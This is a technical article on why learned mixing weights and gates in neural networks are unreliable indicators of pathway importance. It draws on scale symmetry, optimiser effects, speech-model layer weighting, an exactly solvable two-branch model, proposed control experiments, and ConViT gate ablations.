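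The difference between the squares can take a long time to reach zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used for one of their networks, it halves about every 35,000 steps. Meanwhile, the mixing weight may change for reasons unrelated to the pathway's role. In the example with the large matrix, suppose the loss keeps |a|·‖W‖ at its starting value of 32. As the difference goes from −1,023 to 0, the mixing weight climbs from 1 to about 5.7, while the norm of the matrix falls from 32 to the same value. The mixing weight's trajectory looks like growing reliance on the pathway, although the product never changes.

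### Adam, learning rates and decay-free scalars

The derivation assumes that a and W are updated with the same step size and, if there is weight decay, that they decay at the same rate. Language model training rarely meets these conditions.

Separate learning rates do the least harm. If the mixing weight has learning rate $\eta_a$ and the matrix has $\eta_W$, the constant quantity becomes $a^2/\eta_a - \lVert W\rVert^2/\eta_W$. The plain difference $a^2 - \lVert W\rVert^2$ then changes during training, but two pathways that start alike and use the same pair of rates still rank in the same order. If the rates differ between pathways, the order is not guaranteed.

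Adam is a bigger problem because it scales the step for each matrix entry separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) proves that the difference in squared norms stays constant when all entries share one positive scale and can drift otherwise. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam in which each parameter moves by a fixed amount and its gradient determines only the direction. In their computations, they found no conserved quantity for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each layer is a single number.

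With a step of 0.001, Adam changes a mixing weight of 1 by 0.1%. It moves the entries of the large matrix by the same 0.001, but their typical size is 0.031, so each changes by about 3%. If enough of them move away from zero together, the matrix changes scale far faster than the mixing weight does. Under gradient flow, the mixing weight changes scale faster than the matrix.

The last condition fails when scalars are exempt from weight decay, as they usually are in language models. Decay keeps shrinking the matrix, the loss pushes the product back up, and the mixing weight can grow at no cost. Velikanov, Chahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Multipliers*, looked at this in models from the Falcon team. They attached trained multipliers to the matrices and trained them with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Under AdamW, random noise in the gradients makes a matrix grow and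 decay makes it shrink, and its norm settles where the two balance:

$$\lVert W\rVert \propto \sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$$

Neither the learning rate η nor the decay λ depends on the data. To check how much the data matters, Velikanov and colleagues fed AdamW purely random gradients. Under strong decay, the norm of the simulated matrix followed the same path as the norm of the model's real output matrix, and under weak decay the two paths were close. The trained multipliers, however, did not resemble the simulated ones. When the researchers changed η and λ to make the matrix's equilibrium norm larger or smaller, the multipliers shifted to compensate.

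A multiplier therefore depends partly on the optimiser's settings. Halving the learning rate and doubling the decay halves the norm of the matrix, so the multiplier must roughly double to keep the output the same. Someone comparing two runs with different settings could easily mistake this for a change in what the network relies on. Within a single run, the same equilibrium is helpful because if the pathways' last matrices have the same shape and settings, they should settle at similar norms, and differences in scale then have to show up in the multipliers or in the inputs to those matrices.

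Velikanov and colleagues also saw multipliers drift in ways that don't affect the output. In attention, where only the product of the query and key multipliers matters, the product stayed stable while their ratio kept changing. The outputs of the residual blocks grew throughout training, because the normalisation at the end of the network removes any common factor. Some runs diverged, but a weight decay of 0.002 on the multipliers was enough to suppress the drift. Drift between a mixing weight and its own matrix doesn't change the contribution norms, but all the norms rise when the outputs grow together, while the shares stay the same in both cases.

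### Large weights and important neurons

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues tested the link between size and importance more directly, using ordinary weights. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and measured each neuron's importance by its Shapley value, which is its average effect on accuracy across many combinations of removed neurons. They compared this value with the average absolute size of the weights going into and out of the neuron.

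Without regularisation (a penalty on the size of the weights), the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 neurons, just enough for the task, and rose in larger networks. With L1 regularisation, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, the correlation was high at every size.

Dixit and colleagues suggest that every neuron contributes in a minimal network, so size does little to distinguish them, while a penalty pushes weights towards zero unless they reduce the loss enough to offset it. Their results for 200-neuron networks fit this. Removing the 40 most important neurons reduced the regularised networks to chance accuracy but left the unregularised one at 50%. Removing the other 160 instead made no difference to the regularised networks.

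Scale symmetry may also account for part of the correlation. In a network of ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the weights' average size but not the neuron's effect on the output. An L1 penalty favours one scaling over the others, because for a given function it is lowest when each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal total absolute size. Mixing weights trained without a penalty are closer to the unregularised case, in which size was least informative.

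*Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, July 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single weight. Chen and colleagues ranked all the weights of an image network by absolute size, then ranked them again by the effect on accuracy of setting each one to zero. At most about 25% of the weights in the top 10% by size were also in the top 10% by effect, compared with the 10% expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

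The low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems. Zeroing a single weight usually changes very few test predictions, so ties and noise must determine much of the ranking by effect. Ranking the weights of all layers in one list is also a problem, because doubling one layer of a ReLU network and halving the next can change the order of the list without changing the network's function.

When Chen and colleagues changed many weights at once, size mattered more. Some ways of perturbing the largest 10% reduced accuracy by 45–80%, while perturbing the same number of randomly chosen weights reduced it by 3–7%. But about a third of the largest weights had minimal impact. Networks retrained without their largest 10% of weights stayed 10–20% below their original accuracy. Removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% caused nearly all of this lasting damage, and the networks recovered almost fully from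 losing the other large weights. Size therefore separated groups of weights that matter from groups that don't, but it was a poor guide to any individual weight. This matters for mixing weights because a reading of them usually concerns two or three individual numbers.

### Learned averages over the layers of a frozen model

Researchers often adapt a frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, to a new task by training a weighted average of its layers and putting a small network on top. *Deep Contextualized Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method for ELMo, using softmax weights and a single overall scaling factor. Training can't rescale the frozen layers, so there is no scale symmetry between them and the weights. Comparing the weights can still mislead, because the layers may have very different scales from the start. The paper notes that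 normalising each layer before weighting it sometimes helped.

Speech research has the most evidence on this. SUPERB, a benchmark for speech models, feeds a weighted sum of a frozen model's layer outputs to a small network for each task. Many papers have interpreted the weights as measures of each layer's importance. *VARAN* (2025) gives the example of WavLM, a speech model whose early and middle layers received larger weights on tasks that depend on who is speaking. Earlier work took the larger weights as a sign that these layers were important.

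*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), a study built on SUPERB, found that in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer's output has very small values compared with the other layers, and its weight is extremely large. In wav2vec 2.0, that layer contains little useful information. The study infers that the weights both even out the scales of the layers and pick out the informative ones.

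The study then normalised every layer before weighting, which did not affect task performance. It compared the new weights with the score of each layer on its own, scoring only the odd-numbered layers to save computation.

| Task | Rank correlation of layer weight with single-layer score |
|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.71 |
| Speaker identification | 0.49 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.39 |
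| Emotion recognition | 0.37 |
| Voice conversion | −0.69 |

Better layers tended to get larger weights on four of the five tasks, so the study goes too far in calling the layer weights uninformative. But the weights would be a poor way to choose a layer. For speaker identification, the layer with the largest weight was not the best layer in either wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large.

In voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, the learned weights can favor the wrong layers. The best layers for this task contain little information about the original speaker. According to the study, layers rich in that information mislead training, and the converted speech then keeps traces of the original voice. The weights reflect what helped during training, while the score measures conversion from speakers who were not in the training data.

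Other speech studies report similar results. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.66 between layer weights and single-layer performance across ten task-model pairs. A general measure of how well each layer's output matches the identity of the spoken word, which requires no training on the task, had a correlation of 0.90 with single-layer performance. In *Boosting Self-Supervised Embeddings for Speech Enhancement* (2022), the weights had a correlation of at least 0.85 with how much each layer's output changes when noise is added to the recording, after the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0 were excluded for odd behaviour. That is good evidence that the weights track something real in enhancement, though the change in output isn't a measure of each layer's performance. *Investigating self-supervised learning for speech enhancement and separation*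 (2022) found that lower layers generally got larger weights in most models, but the best single layer of HuBERT Large for enhancement was the 12th.

Some models also need a correction for trained matrices between the layers and the sum. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (2024) studies a speaker-recognition network whose blocks have outputs of different widths, so a trained matrix first maps each output to a common width. The paper multiplies each mixing weight by the norm of its matrix. This product stays the same if one is scaled up and the other is scaled down by the same factor, but it ignores the size of the matrix's input. A block with tiny outputs may need a large matrix to contribute as much as the other blocks, and the corrected weight would then overstate its contribution. Measuring the length of the vector that enters the sum avoids this problem and requires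 only a forward pass.

Neighbouring layers of a deep model often produce similar outputs, so their weights can be ambiguous even after the scales are corrected. If layers 10 and 11 were identical, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 would give the same sum as 0.1 and 0.3, and therefore the same loss. This may be why the SUPERB study found that the weights did not follow the smooth change in information from layer to layer. Contribution norms and shares would split the credit between the two layers just as arbitrarily.

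Training doesn't always find the best weights either. A weighted sum could match any single layer by putting almost all its weight on that layer, but in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* the best single layer did at least as well as the weighted sum on most tasks.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, compared layer weights with a measure that treats overlapping layers differently. They summarised each task's weights by their centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by the softmax weights. For the other measure, they trained a series of classifiers, the first using only layer 0, the next using layers 0 and 1, and so on, and credited each layer with the improvement from adding it.

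An invented example shows how much the centre of gravity of the weights can differ from the average layer weighted by improvement. Suppose layers 0 to 3 have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so the centre of gravity is layer 2.0. Suppose also that accuracy is 70% with layer 0 alone, 90% once layer 1 is available, and 92% with layer 2, with no further gain from layer 3. The improvements are 20, 2 and 0 points, so the average layer weighted by improvement is (20 × 1 + 2 × 2)/22, or about 1.1. Layers 2 and 3 can have large weights because they still carry the information that first became available at layer 1.

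Tenney and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the 24-layer version of BERT. The centres of gravity all fell near the middle of the network or somewhat above it, while the cumulative measure placed simple grammatical tasks such as part-of-speech tagging near the bottom. The cumulative measure has its own bias, because it always attributes information to the earliest layer that has it. Adding layers from the top down would attribute it to the latest one.

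## What moves a mixing weight during training

Gradient descent moves a mixing weight in whichever direction lowers the loss at that moment. How fast the weight moves depends on how useful the pathway is, but also on the size of the pathway's output, what the other pathways already supply, and the optimiser's settings. The weights of two equally useful pathways can therefore follow very different trajectories.

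### The gradient on a weight

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined output y, which is the direction in which a change in y would raise the loss fastest. If a free scalar $a_i$ grows by a small amount ε, then y moves by $\varepsilon f_i$ and the loss changes by ε times the inner product of g and $f_i$. So

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \langle g, f_i\rangle$$

averaged over the batch. Doubling the pathway's output doubles this gradient, although scale symmetry makes the size of the output largely arbitrary.

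With a softmax, raising one raw parameter $p_i$ changes all the weights. Its own weight rises at rate $a_i(1-a_i)$ and every other weight $a_j$ falls at rate $a_i a_j$. Adding up the effects on the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i} = a_i\langle g, f_i\rangle - a_i\sum_j a_j\langle g, f_j\rangle = a_i\,\langle g,\; f_i - y\rangle$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this formula for attention within a sequence, and *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* has the same term for mixing over earlier layers.

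Subtracting y makes softmax weights compete. Suppose two pathways each have a weight of 0.5, and their outputs have inner products of −1 and −3 with g. Adding more of either output would lower the loss. But the inner product for the mixture is −2, so the gradients on the raw parameters are +0.5 and −0.5, and gradient descent lowers the first weight. A useful pathway can therefore lose weight just because another one has improved. *xHC* (2026), a variant of hyper-connections with sixteen residual streams, scores the streams with sigmoids instead of a softmax "to reduce winner-take-all routing".

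Once training has converged, the average gradient on every free scalar is zero, whether or not the network relies on its pathway. A small gradient therefore isn't evidence that a pathway is unimportant. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the weight, whereas ablation measures the effect of setting it to zero.

### A model with an exact solution

A model with two branches shows how these forces act during training. The first branch outputs 0.5z₁ and the second outputs 4z₂, where z₁ and z₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The target is 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. Only the two mixing weights train, by gradient flow on half the mean squared error, and both start at zero. The weights that fit the target exactly are 1.2 and 0.2.

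The equations of motion are

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = 0.66 - 0.25a_1 - 1.8a_2, \qquad \frac{da_2}{dt} = 5.36 - 1.8a_1 - 16a_2$$

The constants 0.66 and 5.36 are the average products of each branch's output with the target. The outputs have mean squares of 0.25 and 16, and their average product with each other is 1.8. The solution is

$$a_1 = 1.2 - 0.037e^{-16.2t} - 1.163e^{-0.047t}$$
$$a_2 = 0.2 - 0.331e^{-16.2t} + 0.131e^{-0.047t}$$

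Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.01, time 10 is step 1,000.

| Time | First weight | Second weight | Squared error | Increase in error if first weight is zeroed | Increase in error if second weight is zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.864 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 1.72 |
| 5.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 1.45 |
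| 10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.234 | 0.86 |
| End | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.360 | 0.64 |

At the start, the gradient on the second weight is eight times the gradient on the first, almost entirely because the second branch's output is eight times as large. The second weight peaks at 0.33 at time 0.42. This is close to 0.335, its best value if the second branch were the only one, because z₂ can substitute for most of z₁. By then, 97% of the squared error is gone, and the rest is mostly the part of z₁ that z₂ can't supply. The first branch fits that part slowly, with the remaining distance halving about every 15 units of time, and as it does, the second weight falls back to 0.2.

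From time 5.5 onward the first weight is the larger one, but at every point in the table after the start, zeroing the second does more damage. At time 10 the damage is 14 times as great. Contribution norms rank the branches correctly here (0.24 and 1.13 at time 10, 0.6 and 0.8 at the end). For squared error, there is an exact relation between the contribution and the cost of removing it:

$$\text{increase in squared error} = a_i^2\,E[f_i^2] - 2a_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

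At convergence the gradient is zero, so only the squared contribution norm remains. For the first branch at time 10, the squared norm term is 0.056 and the gradient term is 0.032, so over a third of the damage comes from its weight still rising.

Refitting the other weight after the removal gives much smaller errors. Without the first branch, the second weight moves to 0.335 and the squared error is 0.068. Without the second branch, the first weight moves to 2.64 and the squared error is 0.122. These errors are 19% of 0.36 and 0.64, because a correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 of each signal's variance independent of the other. They don't depend on when in training the removal happens, so the part of the task that only the second branch can do stays the same while the second weight falls by almost 40% from its peak.

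### How an early lead can grow

In a real network, the pathways are trained along with their mixing weights. The gradient that reaches a pathway's output is $a_i g$, where $a_i$ is the pathway's mixing weight and $g$ is the gradient at the mixed output. Under plain gradient descent, a pathway with a larger weight therefore learns faster and becomes more useful, which raises its weight further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this loop for attention, where positions with more weight also receive larger updates to their content. If the network computes the weight from the pathway's own output, as in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, the pathway receives a second gradient through the weight and can also learn outputs that raise it.

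A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each of two pathways has a mixing weight and two trained layers, each a single number. All three numbers in a pathway start at the same value w, so the pathway multiplies its input by w³. Both pathways receive the same input, and together they have to reproduce it. If r is the remaining shortfall, then dw/dt = w²r, so 1/w falls at the same rate in both pathways and the difference between their values of 1/w stays constant.

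When the mixing weights start at 0.11 and 0.10, they end at 0.95 and 0.51, and their pathways supply 87% and 13% of the output. When they start at 0.011 and 0.010, the pathway with the larger weight supplies 99.9%. Neither pathway is ever better at the task, and either could do it alone. If each pathway had only one trained layer, the ratio of the weights would stay at 1.1, and the pathways would supply 55% and 45% of the output.

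For a chain of L numbers per pathway, the growth rates of w differ by a factor of $(w_1/w_2)^{L-1}$. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, use this formula to explain why gradient flow tends to concentrate each feature in one pathway. (They write it for the strength of the whole pathway, where the exponent should be 2 − 2/L, but a lead still grows whenever L is above 2.)

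They also show that a large step size can undo one pathway's lead. The sharpness of a minimum is its greatest curvature, and gradient descent can't settle where the sharpness exceeds 2 divided by the step size. In the example above, the 87–13 split has a sharpness of about 2.7, while an even split has about 2.4. A step size of 0.8 sets the limit at 2.5, so gradient descent could settle at the even split but not at the 87–13 split. In Kim and Lee's 20-layer linear networks, and in a small nonlinear network, one pathway first took over the signal. The loss then began to oscillate, and part of the signal moved to the other pathway. Both pathways could do the same job, so the dominant pathway's late decline was an effect of the step size. These are small networks trained with plain gradient descent, so it's unclear how often this happens in larger models.

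Adam weakens the loop because it largely cancels any constant factor in a gradient. In a simplified Adam that moves every number by a fixed amount, the pathways that start at 0.11 and 0.10 grow by equal amounts and finish with 51% and 49% of the output. But Adam does not cancel differences between inputs. If a gate is open on code and nearly closed on prose, the pathway's gradient comes mostly from code, so the pathway can still specialise.

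A pathway can also win because it learns faster. According to Kim and Lee, gradient flow favours the shallower of two pathways when their depths differ. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) explains competition between pathways in gated linear networks by giving each pathway its own dataset statistics, which depend on the examples that activate it. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the idea to a network with ReLU activations. When the researchers trained all six candidate modules for a task at once, the modules that covered two contexts won, and those that covered only one stayed inactive. Small initial differences may also matter in hyper-connections. Summarising earlier work, Zhao and colleagues note that breaking the initial symmetry between streams can reduce the dominance of a single stream.

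### What the shape of a curve can mean

A rise in a mixing weight means that a larger value would have reduced the loss at that moment, but the reason may be temporary. In the two-branch model, the second weight rises early because its branch has a large output and can compensate for the other branch. The first weight rises almost entirely after 97% of the squared error has gone, yet its branch ends up accounting for 0.36 of squared error, so a late rise does not mean that a branch has a minor role. A late rise can also occur when weight decay shrinks the pathway's last matrix and the mixing weight grows to compensate, in which case the pathway's contribution stays flat.

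A plateau is the hardest shape to interpret. In the model, the second weight stays between 0.32 and 0.33 from time 0.3 to time 2. A run stopped there would look settled even though the second weight is near its peak and the first, which later reaches 1.2, is only at 0.14.

Saturation can produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop, even if the gradient on the gate never changes. For a sigmoid gate a under gradient flow, with a constant gradient G with respect to a, da/dt = −G a²(1 − a)². The gate takes a time of 108/G to fall from 0.99 to 0.5, and it spends 88% of that time above 0.9. With a fixed step in the raw parameter, as in the simplified Adam, it still spends 52% of the time above 0.9. Someone reading such a curve could easily look for an event that caused the drop when there was none.

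The learning rate can also be too low for the weight to get anywhere. Hugging Face's *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce Infini-attention, a design in which sigmoid gates mix ordinary attention with a compressed memory of earlier text. After further training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, about 95% of the gates were near 0.5. The researchers estimated that the raw parameters could have moved by only 0.03 in the whole run. This would keep every gate between about 0.4925 and 0.5075. (The post gives an even narrower range, which corresponds to a movement of about 0.003.)

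You can check before training whether a gate can move far enough at a given learning rate. With Adam, the farthest a parameter can move is roughly the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. Moving a sigmoid gate from 0.5 to 0.98 requires changing its raw parameter by about 4. That takes at least 13,000 steps in one direction at a learning rate of 0.0003, but only 400 at 0.01.

Hugging Face raised the gates' learning rate to 0.01. The gates then moved, but they stopped changing after 5,000 steps, with about 95% of them between 0.4 and 0.5. Weight decay may have caused this, because it pulls the raw parameter towards zero and the gate towards 0.5. The training sequences might also have contained too few segments to make the memory worth using. The researchers removed the weight decay and increased the number of segments to sixteen, and the gates spread over the whole range from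 0 to 1. Since they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered. The original plateau near 0.5 was an effect of the training set-up, so it didn't show that the network relied equally on attention and memory.

A plateau can also reflect the training data. In *Probing the Limits of Compressive Memory*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model with the same design, and the average weight on memory settled near 0.30. They attribute this to short documents, since the median length was 418 tokens and the memory only comes into use after a segment of 1,024. If they are right, the plateau reflects how often the training documents were long enough to use the memory, and the model might rely on memory more with longer documents.

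The explanation is plausible, but the curve is weak evidence for it. The average stays between about 0.30 and 0.33, so most of the preference for local attention was already there when the curve began. The learning rates over the 30,000 steps add up to about 1. If the gates shared that learning rate and used the common form of the hard sigmoid, which has a slope of 1/6, no gate could have moved by more than about 0.17. A run with longer documents and one with different starting values would show how much of the 0.30 comes from the data.

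Finally, a softmax weight can stop at a middling value because the rest of the network has made further movement unnecessary. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2023), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, built a task in which the network sees several images and only one of them determines the label. It gives each image a softmax weight, averages them, and classifies the average. These weights apply to parts of the input instead of pathways, but the mathematics is the same. In a simplified linear version, the score ν that controls the weight α of the right image grows at the rate

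$$\frac{d\nu}{dt} = \frac{C-1}{C}\cdot\frac{\mu\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{e^{\alpha\mu} + C - 1}$$

where C is the number of classes and μ is the scale of the classifier. With three classes and α = 0.6, this rate falls about fifteenfold as μ grows from 2 to 10. The classifier becomes confident enough to make up for the diluted input, and little incentive to raise α remains.

In one experiment with five images and three classes, the network classified 75.3% of test examples correctly, but only 37.1% of examples had both a high weight on the right image and a high probability for the right class. A different loss, which averages the predictions for the separate images, raised this figure to 62.0%, with an accuracy of 77.9%. The other four images never carried any information about the label, so the weight they kept did not show that the network needed them. The effect isn't universal, because in a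 version built from a dataset with 100 classes, the ordinary averaging method already reached 79.2%.

When a pathway's weight falls late in training, another pathway has often taken over some of its work. This happens to the second weight in the two-branch model, where the fall reflects a real decline in contribution. A late fall could also come from softmax competition, from a growing output that lets the weight shrink, or from oscillations like those Kim and Lee describe. None of these causes implies that the pathway has become useless. In the two-branch model, removing the second branch after the fall still harms performance more than removing the first.

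A mixing weight can cross zero when its branch changes roles during training. In the two-branch model, if the first weight starts at 4 and the second at 0, the first branch initially contributes far too much. The second weight falls to −0.11 by time 0.3 to subtract the excess, then rises, crosses zero at about time 9.7 and ends at 0.2 as before. At the crossing, the second branch switches from correcting the first to adding to it. Ablating it at that point would change nothing, but ablating it at the end of training raises the squared error by 0.64. In other networks, a weight may stay near zero because its pathway contributes nothing useful, and the two cases can't be told apart from a single checkpoint.

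### Four controls

The simplest control is to train again from another initial value. If the first weight in the two-branch model starts at 2 instead of 0, the second weight quickly reaches 0.11 and then climbs to 0.2. In the original run it fell to 0.2 late in training, although the branches and the target were the same. Only the final value is common to both runs, so only that value can be evidence about the branches. In the example with two identical pathways, even the final values depend on the start, and swapping the initial weights changes which pathway ends with the larger weight. Training again with the weights swapped is the quickest way to find out whether a pathway's larger weight reflects the pathway itself or only its initial value.

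A second control changes the learning rate of the mixing weights. Multiplying it by ten in the two-branch model gives weights of 1.19 and 0.20 at time 10, instead of 0.47 and 0.28. If a higher rate changes where the curves end, the original run had not converged. Multiplying only the first weight's rate by 64 has the same effect on its contribution as making the first branch's output eight times larger, which would match the second branch's output. The first weight then overshoots to 1.34 and sinks to 1.2, while the second rises throughout, ending at 0.2. The late fall now occurs in the first weight instead of the second, so it can't be evidence that the second branch in particular was losing its role.

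The choice of optimiser matters in the same way. With the simplified Adam, the model's two weights rise together to 0.30, then the first continues to 1.2 while the second falls to 0.2.

The third control shifts the learning rate schedule. Suppose the learning rate falls by 90% at time 10. By time 20, the first weight has reached only 0.51, compared with 0.74 without the drop, and its curve bends sharply into what looks like a plateau. If the drop comes at time 20 instead, so does the bend. The schedule causes the features that move with it, so any that stay at the same step must have another cause. The same test works for a change in the training data, such as a switch to longer documents.

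The fourth control is a dummy branch that outputs random noise, as a baseline for a useless pathway's curve. In the two-branch model, the weight of a noise branch with output size c shrinks as $e^{-c^2t}$. If the weight starts at 0.5 and c = 0.1, it is still 0.45 at time 10, close to the first branch's 0.47. With c = 0.5, the size of the first branch's output, it has fallen to 0.04. The dummy therefore has to match the real branch in output size as well as starting weight. A noise branch with no trainable layers also can't benefit from a growing lead, so a stricter version gives it the same layers as the real pathway and feeds them random vectors.

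Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, tested DARTS with only two candidate operations, a convolution and an operation that replaced its input with noise. DARTS designs networks by training a softmax over candidate operations at each connection and keeping the ones with the largest weights. It is better known for choosing too many skip connections, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, five of the eight operations it selected in this test were noise. After retraining, networks found this way had a test error of 6.95%, compared with 4.17% when Zela and colleagues stopped the search early, before the curvature of the loss grew too large.

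The search network's error kept falling on the data used to train the mixing weights, so an ordinary training curve would not have revealed the problem. DARTS trains its mixing weights on different data from the rest of the network, so this failure may not carry over to ordinary training. But in any network where a noise branch ends up with one of the largest weights, the weights do not rank the branches by usefulness.

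## Published readings: gates in a vision transformer and scalars in a language model

Few published curves of mixing weights come with enough other measurements to check what they mean. Two exceptions are the curves for the gates of ConViT, a 2021 image transformer, and for the scalars of modded-nanogpt, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible.

### Position and content in ConViT

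d'Ascoli and colleagues designed ConViT to start out much like a convolutional network and to move away from that if training favoured it. In each of the first ten layers, attention head h at patch i gives patch j the weight

$$A^h_{ij} = (1-\sigma(\lambda_h))\,\text{softmax}_j(Q^h_i \cdot K^h_j) + \sigma(\lambda_h)\,\text{softmax}_j(v^h \cdot r_{ij})$$

The first softmax compares the content of the two patches. The second depends only on the offset δ from patch i to patch j, through three trained numbers per head. At the start of training, the positional score is

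$$v \cdot r_{ij} = -\alpha\lVert\delta - \Delta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

so the head attends most to the patch at offset Δ, and more narrowly the larger α is. Nine heads with nine neighbouring offsets imitate a 3 × 3 convolution.

Scale symmetry is less of a problem here than in most designs. Each softmax sums to 1 and both pathways average the same value vectors, so training can't rescale one pathway's output independently of the other's. A nearly closed gate therefore limits the positional contribution. If the gate is 0.01, that contribution can't be longer than 1% of the longest value vector.

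Gates in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because an average of many unrelated vectors is short. Suppose content attention spreads evenly over 100 patches with unrelated value vectors of length 1, while positional attention selects a single patch. The content average would have a length of about 0.1, and the positional average a length of 1. With the gate at its starting value of 0.73, position would contribute a vector of length 0.73 and content one of length only 0.027.

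In ConViT-S, the nine-head version, the mean gate fell in every layer over 300 epochs of training on ImageNet (about 1.28 million labelled images). The mean reached about 0 in layers 6 to 10, and d'Ascoli and colleagues conclude that these layers practically ignore position. Some heads in layers 1 to 5 kept high gates.

Training could have moved the gates far from their starting values. The run had about 375,000 steps and a peak learning rate of at least 0.0005, so even at half that rate on average, Adam could have moved a raw parameter by about 90. Moving it from 1 to −5, which takes the gate from 0.73 to 0.007, requires a change of only 6. Weight decay can't explain the closed gates, since it pulls a gate towards 0.5. The high gates in the lower layers are weaker evidence, because a gate still near 0.73 may be there only because it started there and training had little effect on it.

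The fall may mean that position became less useful, or only that content attention, which starts with untrained queries and keys, improved.

The way the layer combines the two pathways also affects which one the network relies on. When d'Ascoli and colleagues added the positional and content scores before a single softmax, the network stayed in its convolutional configuration and made little use of content. It outperformed a plain transformer early in training but fell behind later. The two ways of combining the pathways thus led to opposite outcomes in the upper layers, even though the sources of information and the task were the same.

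Content attention can itself be local, so even a fully closed gate doesn't show that a layer works without locality. The paper tracks the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to in DeiT, a plain transformer with no positional pathway. This distance fell in all layers during the first few epochs, then stayed low in the lower layers and gradually rose again in the upper ones.

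Content attention can find neighbouring patches because both models add a position embedding to each patch before the first layer. This vector encodes the patch's place in the image. Removing the embeddings at test time cut accuracy from 72.2% to 38.3% in the smallest DeiT and from 73.1% to 67.1% in the smallest ConViT. ConViT depends on them much less, but its content pathway still carries some information about position.

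An open gate can also be mistaken for evidence that a head is local. If α shrinks towards 0, positional attention becomes an even average over the whole image, so a head with an open gate isn't local. The paper's attention maps include heads with high gate values that had broadened their span. The distance measure covers both pathways together, so it is a better measure of locality than the gates. In ConViT-S, this distance grew in every gated layer but ended lower than in DeiT.

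### What ConViT's ablations test

d'Ascoli and colleagues also retrained a larger version, ConViT-S+, with parts of the design frozen or removed.

| Network | Accuracy, all of ImageNet | Accuracy, a tenth of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ConViT-S+ | 82.2% | 59.7% |
| Gates frozen at 0.5 | 82.0% | 57.4% |
| No convolutional start | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| No convolutional start, gates frozen at 0.5 | 81.6% | 54.6% |
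| No positional attention (plain DeiT) | 79.1% | 47.8% |

Freezing the gates tests whether they need to be trainable. With all the data, making them trainable made a difference of only 0.2 points, which may be noise because the table doesn't report variation across runs. With a tenth of the data, trainable gates improved the result by 2.3 points, whether or not the network had a convolutional start.

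This result shows that closing the upper gates wasn't necessary for good accuracy. A network that had to keep them half open was almost as accurate, perhaps because it could make the positional attention harmless by spreading it out. The result doesn't show whether layers 6 to 10 can do without position, because the frozen gates kept position at half of the mixture in every head.

Another variant of ConViT-S+, with all the attention in the first ten layers frozen at its convolutional initialization, reached 78.6% accuracy, only half a point below the plain transformer. This also suggests that a large change in the type of attention can have a small effect on accuracy if the other layers adapt to it during training.

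The last row of the table tests positional attention as a whole by retraining, and it shows a clear loss. A test of the claim about layers 6 to 10 would retrain the network with the gates at 0 in those layers only. The closest experiment in the paper used 100 of ImageNet's classes and varied the number of layers with a positional pathway. Final accuracy rose with the number of such layers, and after 20 epochs, nine of them nearly doubled accuracy on test images. Most of the benefit may have come from the lower layers. But positional attention in the upper layers may also have been useful early in training, before content attention had learned much, without leaving a trace in the final gates.

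The supplement has a more direct test, in which d'Ascoli and colleagues set the gates of a trained ConViT-Ti, the smallest version, to 1 or 0. This removes one kind of attention without retraining. With the gates unchanged, accuracy was 73.1%.

| Layers changed | Content removed | Position removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 46.8% |

The paper's discussion implies that the rows cover the first three layers, the first five, and all ten. If so, removing position from layers 6 to 10 as well lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, from 53.1% to 46.8%. According to the gate curves, ConViT-Ti uses position only up to layer 4. But setting a gate to 0 has no effect if it is already 0, so some of the upper gates must have been open enough to affect accuracy. The drop may be larger than it would be in an intact network, because layers 1 to 5 had already lost their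 positional attention, but it is still large for layers that barely use position.

The comparison broadly supports the curves, since removing content from the upper layers did far more damage than removing position. But removing one pathway also increases the weight on the other. If a head has a gate of 0.9, content has a weight of 0.1, and setting the gate to 0 to remove position raises that weight to 1. Some of the damage in the lower layers may come from this tenfold increase rather than from the loss of position.

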